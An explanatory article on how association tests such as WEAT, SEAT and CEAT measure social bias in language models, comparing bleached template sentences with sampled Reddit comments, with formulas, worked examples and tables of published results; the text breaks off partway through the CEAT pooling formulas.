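# Reddit comments versus template sentences in tests of language-model bias

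## How association tests score bias, and why they need sentences

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. It also picks up the writers' associations, such as which first names appear near words for careers and which near words for family. A bias probe is a test that feeds chosen words or sentences to a language model and scores how strongly it links social groups with attributes. The best-known probes are based on a psychology experiment, and researchers first ran them on single words. Newer models represent a word differently in each sentence, so researchers have to supply sentences to test them. In 2019 researchers mostly wrote short template sentences, such as "This is Emily". From 2020 some used comments from the discussion site Reddit instead.

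### From reaction times to word vectors

*Measuring individual differences in implicit cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words into categories, two of which share a response key. People answer faster when they closely associate the two categories that share a key (flowers and pleasant words) than when they don't (insects and pleasant words). The test uses this difference in speed as its measure of association.

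In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in April 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted this design from people to word embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) a model uses to represent words. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses four sets of words. Two sets of target words, X and Y, represent the groups being compared, such as European American and African American first names. Two sets of attribute words, A and B, represent the qualities being tested for association with those groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant things.

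In place of a reaction time, WEAT takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Words that keep similar company in the training text end up with vectors that point in similar directions, which is why a high cosine can serve as a sign of association. The association score of a single word w is a difference between two averages:

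s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size d then compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, the tester runs a permutation test on the sums of the scores:

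S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

The tester pools all the target words, divides them into two equal halves in every possible way, and computes S afresh for each division (Xᵢ, Yᵢ). The p-value is the share of divisions that beat the real one:

p = share of divisions for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

Two sets of 32 names allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ divisions, too many to go through. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022), a critical comparison of the tests that grew out of WEAT, reports that Caliskan and colleagues therefore drew at most 100,000 divisions and fitted a normal curve to the results.

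### Four words, worked through

Suppose X holds *orchid* and *tulip*, Y holds *termite* and *wasp*, and the attributes are pleasant and unpleasant words. The association scores, invented for this example, are as follows.

| Word | Set | s(w, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| orchid | X | 0.10 |
| tulip | X | 0.06 |
| termite | Y | −0.04 |
| wasp | Y | 0.00 |

Orchid's score of 0.10 might come from a mean cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.02, a gap of 0.10. Dividing that gap by the sample standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.062, gives a d of about 1.6.

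Researchers usually read d by the conventions for Cohen's d, a standard measure in psychology, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The analogy is loose because the two measures divide by different spreads. Cohen's d uses the spread within each group, which is about 0.028 here and would give a d of 3.5. WEAT uses the spread across all the target words, which includes the gap between the groups, so WEAT's d cannot exceed 2 however cleanly the groups separate.

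The permutation test gives a weaker result. Four words allow six divisions, if swapping the halves counts as a new one. The real division gives S = 0.20, and none of the other five reaches that. The formula above therefore gives p = 0, which is absurd for four words. Husse and Spitz point out that May and colleagues, who adapted WEAT to whole sentences in 2019, replaced "greater than" with "at least". This includes the real division in the count, so p becomes one in six, about 0.17, which is far from significant despite the large d. With eight words in each target set, there are 12,870 divisions and the two rules give nearly the same p.

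Adding 0.30 to each of the four scores leaves the gap, the spread and d unchanged, even though termites and wasps are then closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. So d measures only whether one group leans further than the other, not where either group stands. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, propose reporting a separate effect size for each target group and the underlying associations alongside d.

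### The standard word lists

Caliskan and colleagues took their words from IAT studies, and most later work has reused those words. The ten tests below are numbered C1 to C10 in much of the literature.

| Test | Target words (X / Y) | Attribute words (A / B) | Words per target set | Words per attribute set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 |
| C2 | musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 |
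| C3 | European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 |
| C4 | European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 25 |
| C5 | European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 8 |
| C6 | male / female names | career / family | 8 | 8 |
| C7 | mathematics / arts | male / female terms | 8 | 8 |
| C8 | science / arts | male / female terms | 8 | 8 |
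| C9 | mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 6 | 7 |
| C10 | young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 8 |

C1 and C2 are checks. Hardly anyone disputes that people like flowers better than insects, so a probe that doesn't find this preference in a model probably doesn't work. The other eight tests concern people. On C6, which compares John, Paul and Mike with Amy, Joan and Lisa, Caliskan and colleagues found d = 1.81, while the corresponding IAT study had reported 0.72. They found 1.06 on C7, compared with 0.82 for human subjects, and 1.24 on C8, compared with 1.47. They warn against comparing these pairs of numbers directly, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people.

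A variant of the test that scores one word at a time gives better evidence that the scores track something real. Caliskan and colleagues used it to measure how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women or men, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in 2015 US labor statistics.

The word lists are dated, and some were flawed from the start. Husse and Spitz describe the names as old-fashioned and imprecise, since a first name suggests age and religion as well as race or gender. They say that representing a concept takes at least eight words, and C9 falls short of that. They also consider C9's targets badly defined, because the "mental disease" set consists of words like *sad*, *gloomy* and *tearful*.

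### One vector per word, or one per sentence

None of this required a sentence. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe, a method that computes vectors from how often words occur near one another. They downloaded a set that its developers had already computed from 840 billion words and word-like units from the web, with one vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million entries. Such an embedding is static, meaning that a word has the same vector every time it is used. A tester can simply look up the vector for *orchid* and calculate, but the name Will and the verb *will* share a single vector.

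ELMo (Allen Institute for AI, 2018), BERT (Google, 2018) and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) removed this limitation. These models and later ones produce contextual embeddings, which are vectors that represent a word in one particular sentence. *Wasp* gets different vectors in a sentence about a picnic and a sentence about pollination, so the word no longer has a single vector to look up.

WEAT's formulas still work on such vectors, but they no longer give a single effect size. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, give the example of four sets of five words, with each word occurring in just two sentences. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to pick one vector per word, and each may yield a different effect size. In another of their examples, BERT completed "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but filled in "wit" for both a man and a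 woman "known for" something. A test that used only the second wording would have found no gender difference.

BERT and its successors learned from running text, so a bare word may produce a vector unlike any the model computes in normal use. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, cite this as a reason not to feed in words on their own. They instead take up to 20 sentences from Wikipedia text for each word and average the resulting vectors to get one vector per word. But somebody still had to choose the sentences, and the average hides how much the vectors differed.

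### Cosine scores and probability scores

Tests on contextual models compute their scores in one of two ways. Cosine-based tests apply WEAT's arithmetic to contextual embeddings. Probability-based tests use the model's own estimates of how likely a word or sentence is, rather than its embeddings.

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, devised a probability-based bias score for BERT, which learned by filling in blanked-out words. To test whether BERT links *programmer* with men, they blank out the subject of "he is a programmer" and record the probability of *he* in the gap. That probability may be high simply because *he* is more common than *she*, so they measure it again with *programmer* blanked out too, and take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. They do the same for *she*. The bias score is the difference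 between the two logarithms.

Suppose *he* has a probability of 0.30 when the sentence mentions a programmer and 0.20 when it does not, while *she* has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10. Mentioning a programmer makes *he* 1.5 times as likely and *she* half as likely. The score is the natural logarithm of 1.5 ÷ 0.5, about 1.1, which indicates an association with men.

Kurita and colleagues ran both kinds of score on BERT for five of the standard tests. No association was significant at the 0.01 level with the cosine version, while all five were significant with the probability version, with effect sizes from 0.85 to 1.13. The comparison was not quite even, because the two versions used different words. For the cosine version, they dropped words missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names. With that shortened list, the racial association was no longer significant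 in GloVe either. For the probability version, they replaced the names with a few common words such as *he*, *she*, *black* and *white*.

Husse and Spitz later repeated three of these five probability tests with similarly simplified word lists and got much lower scores on two. Flowers and insects fell from 0.87 to 0.41, and careers and family from 1.12 to 0.54. Neither lower score was significant. Across all their experiments, cosine scores produced more significant results, and they judge these scores more robust, though they note that they had only one probability-based method to compare. Rare words caused particular trouble for that method because their probabilities were too small for the computer to handle. A cosine test needs sentences with one test word each, while Kurita and colleagues' score needs a target word and an attribute word in the same sentence, which is easy to arrange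 in a template but harder to find in a real comment.

Cosine has its own weakness in these models, because their vectors crowd together in similar directions. Ono and colleagues measured the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors and found 0.19 for GloVe, 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2. If this crowding raised all cosines equally, it would cancel out, like the 0.30 in the example above, but it affects some words more than others. They rescaled the vectors so that they varied equally in every direction and reran the ten standard tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's score for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05. The corrected score is surely more believable, since the raw one makes weapons the more pleasant group. But it is hard to predict how much crowding distorts a given result. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had an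 average cosine of 0.95, yet only one of its ten results changed.

Embedding tests also need access to a model's internals. Guo and Caliskan had academic access to OpenAI's GPT-3 but could not include it in their study because the interface returned text but no embeddings. So in practice, embedding tests run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Probability-based tests need less access, but the developer must still disclose the probabilities.

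### Control or coverage

With template sentences, a tester puts every test word into the same few frames. No other word varies, so a difference in score should come from the test words themselves. Guo and Caliskan object that such a score covers only a handful of contexts chosen in advance. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) instead runs WEAT thousands of times on Reddit comments that contain the test words, to cover the range of contexts in which people use them. This reduces the tester's control, because each comment also brings in other words and its writer's opinion of the subject.

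## Template sentences and the meaning they still carry

May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended WEAT from single words to sentences in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each test word into several template sentences, has a model turn each sentence into one vector, and applies WEAT's formulas to those vectors. A first name goes into eight templates, including "This is Katie", "Katie is there" and "Katie is a person", so the 32 names in each target set of C3 become 256 sentences. Nouns also get plural templates, such as "Those are caresses". Adjectives get only three templates.

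May and colleagues wanted to capture what a model associates with a word itself, apart from the contexts in which the word usually occurs. They therefore wanted the templates to be semantically bleached, meaning that they should add nothing to the meaning of the word in the slot, and relied heavily on pointing words like *this*, *here* and *there*. Unlike "This is a wasp", a real sentence about a wasp may well mention a sting, which could move the sentence's vector toward the unpleasant words.

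### SEAT's weak and inconsistent results

May and colleagues ran SEAT on seven sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector. The simplest averaged the static GloVe vectors of the words. For BERT they used the vector of a special marker that opens every input, and for GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, they used the vector at the end of the sentence. They also ran each test on the words alone. The table gives the effect sizes for four of the encoders, with an asterisk marking those that stayed significant at the 0.01 level after correcting for multiple tests.

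| Test | Input | Averaged GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 flowers / insects | bare words | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C1 flowers / insects | templates | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| C3 European American / African American names | bare words | 1.41* | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| C3 European American / African American names | templates | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
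| C6 male / female names, career / family | bare words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| C6 male / female names, career / family | templates | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

With templates, BERT passed the check on flowers and insects, but its scores for race and gender were close to zero. May and colleagues warn against concluding that the newer models were less biased. These models had learned from ordinary text without correction for bias, and SEAT can detect bias but cannot rule it out.

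The GloVe column shows that templates change the result even in the simplest case. *Jamel* has the same GloVe vector in every sentence, so only the added words can explain why the racial effect fell from 1.41 with bare words to 0.52 with templates.

Other results made little sense. C7 and C8 test nearly the same association, C7 for mathematics and C8 for science. Averaged GloVe vectors gave p = 0.00001 on both when the words were in templates, the lowest value the program could return. BERT gave 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, while GPT gave 0.89 and 0.0001. ELMo's results were even stranger on the three racial tests, C3 to C5. C3 has the longest word lists and should detect an association most easily, but ELMo's p-values were 1 on C3, 0.97 on C4 and 0.0001 on C5.

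May and colleagues concluded that a set of names or pleasant words doesn't form one coherent concept for these models. They suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine might be a poor measure of similarity for such vectors. The crowding that Ono and colleagues later measured in BERT and GPT-2 supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

One of their own tests illustrates how far context can move a score. It measures whether a model links male names with competence more strongly than female names, and the names were the same in every version. BERT's effect size was −0.81 with bare words, which favours women, and 0.39 with bleached templates. It reached 1.17 in favour of men with sentences deliberately chosen to carry meaning, such as "Amy is an engineer" and "The engineer is competent".

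### Reading the test word instead of the sentence

In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) kept SEAT's templates but added a word-level test. For "This is Katie", it uses the contextual embedding of *Katie* rather than the sentence-level test's embedding of the whole sentence. They expected this to reduce the template's influence, which might otherwise hide a bias.

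They compared the word-level and sentence-level forms on six contextual models, using tests of gender, race, disability, age and combinations of race and gender. They found a significant association with at least one form in 93 cases. Of these, 35 were significant with both forms, 34 with only the word-level form, and 24 with only the sentence-level form. So in 58 of the 93 cases, or 62%, whether they found a significant association depended on which vector they used.

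Some of the differences were large. On C6, the smaller BERT model scored −0.74 at the sentence level and 0.67 at the word level, which reverses the direction of the association. On a test of names and stereotyped occupations, GPT scored 1.74 at the sentence level and only 0.10 at the word level. Tan and Celis recommend running both forms. This is sensible for finding biases, but it gives testers no rule for choosing between the two results when they disagree.

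Even the sentence-level scores varied between studies. The larger BERT model scored 0.08 on C6 in May and colleagues' study and −0.57 in Tan and Celis's, which reused May and colleagues' code. Exact SEAT scores call for some caution anyway, because researchers later found a coding error in the test.

### The case for templates

Despite these results, templates have advantages. They keep the neighbouring words the same for every group, and they are easy to make because a tester needs only a word list and a few frames.

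Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, stress that templates extend easily to new groups. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on 32 traits, such as *powerless* and *sincere*, and more than fifty groups, from veterans to Amish people. They also tested combinations such as Catholic teenagers. Testers using natural sentences would have to collect new ones for each group and would probably find few for the rarer combinations.

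Cao and colleagues concede that their template sentences are probably unlike those that people write or that the models saw in training. In a pilot study, they compared model scores with human ratings of four groups and chose up to two templates for each pairing of model and scoring method. "That [group] is [trait]" tended to match the ratings best for RoBERTa, while BERT did better with "All [group] are [trait]" or "[Group] should be [trait]". If the templates had carried no meaning of their own, they would have matched the ratings about equally well.

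Choosing templates this way favours those that reproduce human stereotypes, which also affects how to read the final scores. Even so, the best rank correlation with human ratings across 25 groups was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Are bleached templates empty?

A comparison can be fair even if the template carries meaning of its own. If the template shifted every word's association score by the same amount, the shift would cancel, as adding 0.30 did in the example with orchids and wasps. The comparison can become unfair when a template shifts some words' scores more than others.

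Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, used gender and professions to test whether templates carry meaning. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions from each of two lists, one stereotypically female and one stereotypically male. They then computed SEAT scores for these sets under each of nine supposedly bleached templates, eight from SEAT and one from Kurita and colleagues. If the templates carried no meaning, the scores from any two of them should correlate almost perfectly.

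The correlations were very weak, and some were negative. "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" contain the same words in a different order, but their scores had a slightly negative correlation. "The [word] is a person" was among the templates whose scores correlated least with those of the others.

Part of this disagreement may be noise. Random draws from the same list may differ little in how stereotyped they are, so small errors can reorder them. But Delobelle and colleagues repeated the exercise with the word-level form, using the same kind of draws, and found more stable results across templates. Noise in the draws therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, and much of it probably comes from template words that enter the sentence vector. The word-level form reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because BERT still computes a word's vector from the words around it.

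Delobelle and colleagues also measured emptiness directly. They left the slot blank and recorded the probability the model gave to each word that might fill it. Two equally empty templates should give the same probabilities. To measure the difference between a template tᵢ and their reference, t₁ ("This is the [word]"), they used relative entropy:

D(tᵢ ‖ t₁) = sum over all words w of tᵢ(w) × ln(tᵢ(w) ÷ t₁(w))

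Here tᵢ(w) is the probability of w in the slot of template tᵢ. D is 0 when the two templates give identical probabilities. On a weighted geometric average, the words a template makes likely are about twice as probable in that template as in the reference when D is 0.70, and about ten times as probable when D is 2.35. The last column gives D for gendered words only.

| Template | Intended as bleached | D, all words | D, gendered words |
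|---|---|---|---|
| Here is the [word] | yes | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| That is the [word] | yes | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The [word] is there | yes | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The [word] is a person | yes | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The [word] is a [blank] | yes | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The [word] is an engineer | no | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| The [word] is a nurse with superior technical skills | no | 5.02 | 0.72 |

The bleached templates carry less meaning than the two controls at the bottom, at least when all words are counted. On gendered words, SEAT's own templates stay fairly close to the reference, but the template from Kurita and colleagues doesn't. Its value of 0.83 is higher than that of the sentence about a nurse. Templates are bleached to different degrees, and a tester can't reliably judge the degree by looking at a sentence.

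Delobelle and colleagues advise against relying on bleached templates without a validated way to choose them. They recommend combining tests that don't use embeddings directly with tests of how a model performs on an actual task. They make an exception for a word-level test like that of Tan and Celis, because its scores correlated well with gender differences in predicting people's professions from biographies.

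### Wikipedia sentences and GPT-2's pronouns

Researchers can find out what a template contributes by changing it or by comparing it with sentences people wrote for other purposes. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) makes this comparison for gender and occupation in four sizes of GPT-2.

They collected sentences about professions from Wikipedia. They discarded those that described an activity in general, along with professions gendered by definition, such as *actress*, which left 893 professions. They then shortened each sentence, replaced words that gave away the profession with *person*, and added a word such as *where* or *because* so that a pronoun could follow. One resulting prompt is "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". These prompts averaged about 16 words, compared with about four in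 the templates.

The 17 templates took the form "The metalsmith said that" or "The metalsmith was promoted because". For each prompt, Alnegheimish and colleagues computed the absolute difference between GPT-2's probability of continuing with *he* and its probability of continuing with *she*. They ran every prompt with the profession, with *person* in its place, and with the profession deleted. The table gives the average differences.

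| GPT-2 version | Template: profession | Template: *person* | Template: deleted | Wikipedia: profession | Wikipedia: *person* | Wikipedia: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

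For GPT-2 large, the gap was 0.175 with templates and 0.038 with Wikipedia sentences. Most of the template gap had little to do with the profession. Three-quarters of it remained when the sentence was about a *person*, and a third remained when the sentence mentioned nobody. When Alnegheimish and colleagues let the models write without a prompt, all four gave male pronouns a higher probability than female ones. A short template may therefore mainly measure this default preference for male pronouns. Kurita and colleagues' score corrects for the default, so it is less affected.

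The Wikipedia sentences don't isolate the profession either. In GPT-2 large, the gap grew from 0.038 to 0.050 when *person* replaced the name of the profession. This is less surprising given that the rest of the prompt still describes the job, as "crafts objects from silver" does for a silversmith.

The size of the gap also depends on how likely any pronoun is to come next. Among the templates, the gap was about 14 times as large after "cried because" (0.083) as after "wanted that" (0.006), but the ratio of *he* to *she* was lower, at 1.52 compared with 1.98. With *yelled*, the gap was 0.100 before *that* and 0.136 before *because*, while the ratio fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.18. A long prompt ending in *where* may well leave less probability for pronouns of either gender, which could account for some of the difference between 0.175 and 0.038.

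The comparison is weaker evidence about bleached templates and ordinary language than its headline numbers suggest. Its templates use verbs with obvious meanings, such as *drove* and *was promoted*, so they were never bleached in SEAT's sense. The Wikipedia prompts are heavily edited definitions, and the printed examples all follow the pattern "A [profession] is a person who", although people rarely mention a profession in order to define it. The study does show that a pronoun gap in a template can remain after the word it is supposed to measure is removed. Alnegheimish and colleagues themselves say it would be risky to call either kind of prompt more accurate.

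### Wording effects in newer models

Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether larger models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive to wording. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. They gave each model a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Their bias score is the log odds that the model prefers the contradicting continuation, measured over 2,123 pairs. Zero means no overall preference.

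They first presented the sentence on its own, then added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence. InternLM2-7B's score fell from 0.373 to −0.220. It preferred the continuation that contradicts the stereotype in 59% of pairs without the instruction and 45% with it. ArmoRM-8B's score also changed sign, though only from −0.173 to 0.025, while the scores of the other three models they examined closely moved by at most 0.10.

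The separate scores for gender, profession and race were steadier than these totals. Between 13% and 23% of the individual choices changed with the instruction, but the separate scores kept their signs wherever they differed from zero. The total combines categories with opposite tendencies, so a moderate shift can push it across zero. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez kept the inputs identical and changed only the batch size, at most 4.3% of the choices changed, so the instruction clearly had an effect of its own. On a second test, which compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, the instruction changed 9% to 32% of the choices and the batch size alone changed 2% to 20%, so small differences on that test mean little.

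Wording can also change how well a score agrees with human judgment. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) introduces a probability-based score for models that generate text. The score measures how likely each attribute word is to follow a target word in a template, relative to the other attribute words in the test. One template is "These words are associated:" followed by the target word. The other describes a sentence and a word as associated, with the target word placed in the sentence "This is [word]".

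Both templates reproduced the expected direction on all ten standard WEAT tests in GPT-2. The second template did better on finer distinctions, although Hodel and colleagues had designed the first one for single words. For 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation between RPAM and the ratings was 0.57 with the first template and 0.74 with the second. The best earlier method had reached 0.66, so RPAM beat it only with the second template. For the pleasantness of 399 words, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.85.

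They had also refined both templates on GPT-2 by comparing the results with human data, including those word pairs, so the GPT-2 figures probably overstate how well the method works. The results on two seven-billion-parameter Mistral models are better evidence that it works on other models. With the first template, the correlations on the word pairs were 0.65 for the base model and 0.78 for the version trained to follow instructions.

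Some findings hold up much better. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad et al., 2026) tested six decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of labels instead of writing text. Each model rated the residents of 2,000 places around the world for intelligence, work ethic, morality, likability and attractiveness. Every model gave lower ratings on all five qualities to residents of places with higher infant mortality, the study's measure of poverty. This was true whether the prompt gave coordinates, a place name, or both along with nearby places.

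Those three versions change the description of the place but not the question, so they test only part of the wording. Wongso and colleagues also report minimal evidence that the models were tuned to the template. The size of the effect varied much more than its direction. GPT-6 Luna scored close to zero on three of the qualities because it rated almost every place at about 5.0, but its intelligence ratings still tracked infant mortality.

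A tester can also vary the wording. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) replaces the single sentence for each stereotype with a set of paraphrases, with about ten in an average set and 1,960 in English. A result that holds across such a set is less likely to come from one odd phrase. But the paraphrases in a set all express the same stereotype, so testers learn little from them about how a model represents a group in the many sentences that involve no stereotype.

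## How Reddit comments are sampled and pooled into one score

Paraphrases change the wording of a test sentence but keep its meaning. Guo and Caliskan's CEAT lets both vary. It uses sampled sentences, which a tester takes from an existing body of text because they contain a test word. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Search a year of Reddit comments for sentences that contain a test word.
2. Cut each sentence down to a few words on either side of the test word.
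3. Run the shortened sentences through the model and keep the test word's vector from each.
4. Pick one of these vectors at random for every test word.
5. Compute WEAT's effect size from the chosen vectors.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are 10,000 effect sizes.
7. Pool them into a weighted mean, the combined effect size.

### Why Reddit

To measure how an association varies with context, Guo and Caliskan sampled sentences at random from 500 million comments that Reddit users posted in 2014. The sample approximates the full set of contexts in which people use each word. If most comments about wasps concern stings, most of the sampled sentences about wasps will too. CEAT therefore includes the associations that bleached templates are meant to keep out, in proportion to how often they occur.

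Their other reason was that earlier work had found social bias in Reddit comments. They cite Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues (2018), who built *RtGender*, a corpus for studying how people respond differently to men and women.

These two reasons conflict. A tester who wants typical contexts needs a corpus that resembles language in general, and comments from a site known for bias may not resemble it. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that they assume Reddit comments represent naturally occurring sentences, and that the comments also carry their writers' biases. They couldn't check the assumption because they had no reliable data on how often words occur in different contexts. Instead, they compared CEAT's results with associations that IAT studies and WEAT had already documented. That comparison can show whether the scores point in the expected direction, but not whether the contexts are typical.

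### From a comment to a vector

As in other cosine tests, each sentence needs only one test word. CEAT compares the vector for *orchid* with vectors for words like *rainbow* or *vacation* in other people's sentences. It doesn't produce any phrases, though later accounts sometimes get this wrong. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, a 2024 survey, describes CEAT as combining the four word sets into phrases.

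Searching for a single word can return comments that use it in another sense. The insects in C1 include *fly* and *cricket*, the flowers include *rose*, and the male names in C6 include *Bill*, so a plain search will also find comments about air travel, sport, rising prices and legislation. The template "This is a fly" avoids the problem because only the noun fits. Guo and Caliskan consider the test words unambiguous because psychologists chose them to represent one concept each.

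According to Husse and Spitz, CEAT keeps four words before the test word and four after it. If the test word were "wasp" and the comment read "My brother got stung by a wasp at the lake last summer and his arm swelled up", the model would receive only "got stung by a wasp at the lake last". Husse and Spitz also shortened comments in their own experiments. They explain that some are too long for the models to process, and that words matter less the further they are from the test word.

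This cut affects some models more than others. BERT reads in both directions, so all eight neighbouring words can influence its vector for *wasp*. GPT and GPT-2 read from left to right, so their vectors depend only on the word itself and the at most four words kept before it, here "got stung by a". If the test word opens the comment, these two models have no context.

BERT, GPT and GPT-2 split less common words into pieces, called subword tokens, and compute a vector for each piece, so researchers must choose how to represent the whole word. Guo and Caliskan say they use the vector of the last piece because, in a model that reads from left to right, only that piece carries information about the whole word. They did the same for BERT for consistency. Husse and Spitz, however, say that CEAT uses the first piece.

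Husse and Spitz also ran CEAT with the first piece, the last piece and the average of all pieces. The table compares some of their results with the original scores, which come from a run in which every model received the same sentences. I1, one of Guo and Caliskan's own tests, compares the names of African American women and European American men. Its attribute words are traits that people in a psychology study associated with each group.

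| Test | Model | First piece | Average | Last piece | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 European American / African American names | BERT | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| C3 European American / African American names | GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C6 male / female names, career / family | BERT | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| C9 mental / physical disease | BERT | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
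| I1 African American women / European American men | BERT | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| I1 African American women / European American men | GPT-2 | 1.17 | 0.48 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

The choice barely matters on C6, which mostly uses common names and attribute words that a model is less likely to split. On I1, it determines whether GPT-2 shows a very strong association or none. Husse and Spitz conclude that the choice doesn't seem to affect which biases the tests detect, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-2's I1 results. In the four rows where the choice makes the most difference, using the last piece comes closest to the original score, which supports Guo and Caliskan's own description.

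Neither option is clearly right. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of WEAT in many languages, found the test most sensitive when it averaged over both the pieces of a word and all the model's layers. Guo and Caliskan used only the top layer of BERT, GPT and GPT-2, but summed the layers of ELMo.

### Drawing one vector per word

Once every test word has a collection of vectors, the tester picks one vector at random for each word, including the attribute words, and applies WEAT's formulas as before. In a single draw for C1, the vector for each of the 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words comes from a separate sentence, so one effect size uses 100 sentences.

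CEAT samples 10,000 of the possible combinations of contexts. In Guo and Caliskan's example, 20 words with two contexts each already allow 1,048,576 combinations. C6 has 32 words, and 10,000 contexts for each would allow 10¹²⁸. The tester has to reuse a word's sentences only if the word occurs in fewer than 10,000 of them, as rare names may.

The repetition takes computing time. On a single processor, Husse and Spitz took about 452 seconds to run C1 on BERT with CEAT and about 5 seconds with sentence-level SEAT, excluding the time to compute the vectors.

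The scores given earlier for two flowers and two insects can serve as the first of two draws. In the second draw, all four words come from other comments and so have new vectors. The scores for this draw are also invented.

| Word | Set | s, first draw | s, second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| orchid | X | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| tulip | X | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| termite | Y | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| wasp | Y | 0.00 | −0.01 |
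| Gap between the group means | | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Effect size d | | 1.61 | 1.55 |

The gap between flowers and insects falls by 60%, from 0.10 to 0.04, but d falls by only about 4%. The four scores are also closer together, so the smaller gap is still large relative to their spread. A high d therefore means that the two groups' scores overlap little in that draw, even if every word's association is weak. Pooling can't recover the size of the raw gap, because it isn't a separate input to the combined effect size.

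### Pooling the draws

The pooling method comes from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines results from separate studies. Guo and Caliskan treat each draw as a study. They expect an association to be stronger in some contexts than in others, so they use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study, rather than a fixed-effects model, which assumes that all the studies estimate the same true effect.

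Each draw's weight depends on two variances. The within-draw variance is the variance of the target words' association scores in that draw, which is the square of the standard deviation that WEAT divides by. The between-draw variance is a single number for the whole test. It estimates how much the effect sizes differ from draw to draw, beyond what would be expected from the within-draw variances. A draw's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its within-draw variance and the between-draw variance. The combined effect size is the weighted mean of all the effect sizes.

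In symbols, draw i has effect size dᵢ and within-draw variance Vᵢ, and there are N draws. The between-draw variance σ² takes three steps to compute:

Wᵢ = 1 ÷ Vᵢ

Q = sum of Wᵢdᵢ² − (sum of Wᵢdᵢ)² ÷ sum of Wᵢ

c = sum of Wᵢ − (sum of Wᵢ²) ÷ (sum of Wᵢ)

σ² = (Q − (N − 1)) ÷ c, or 0 if Q is smaller than N − 1

Q measures how widely the effect sizes scatter around their weighted mean. N − 1 is the scatter that the model expects if the true effect never changes, and c converts any excess into a variance. The weights and the combined effect size (CES) follow:

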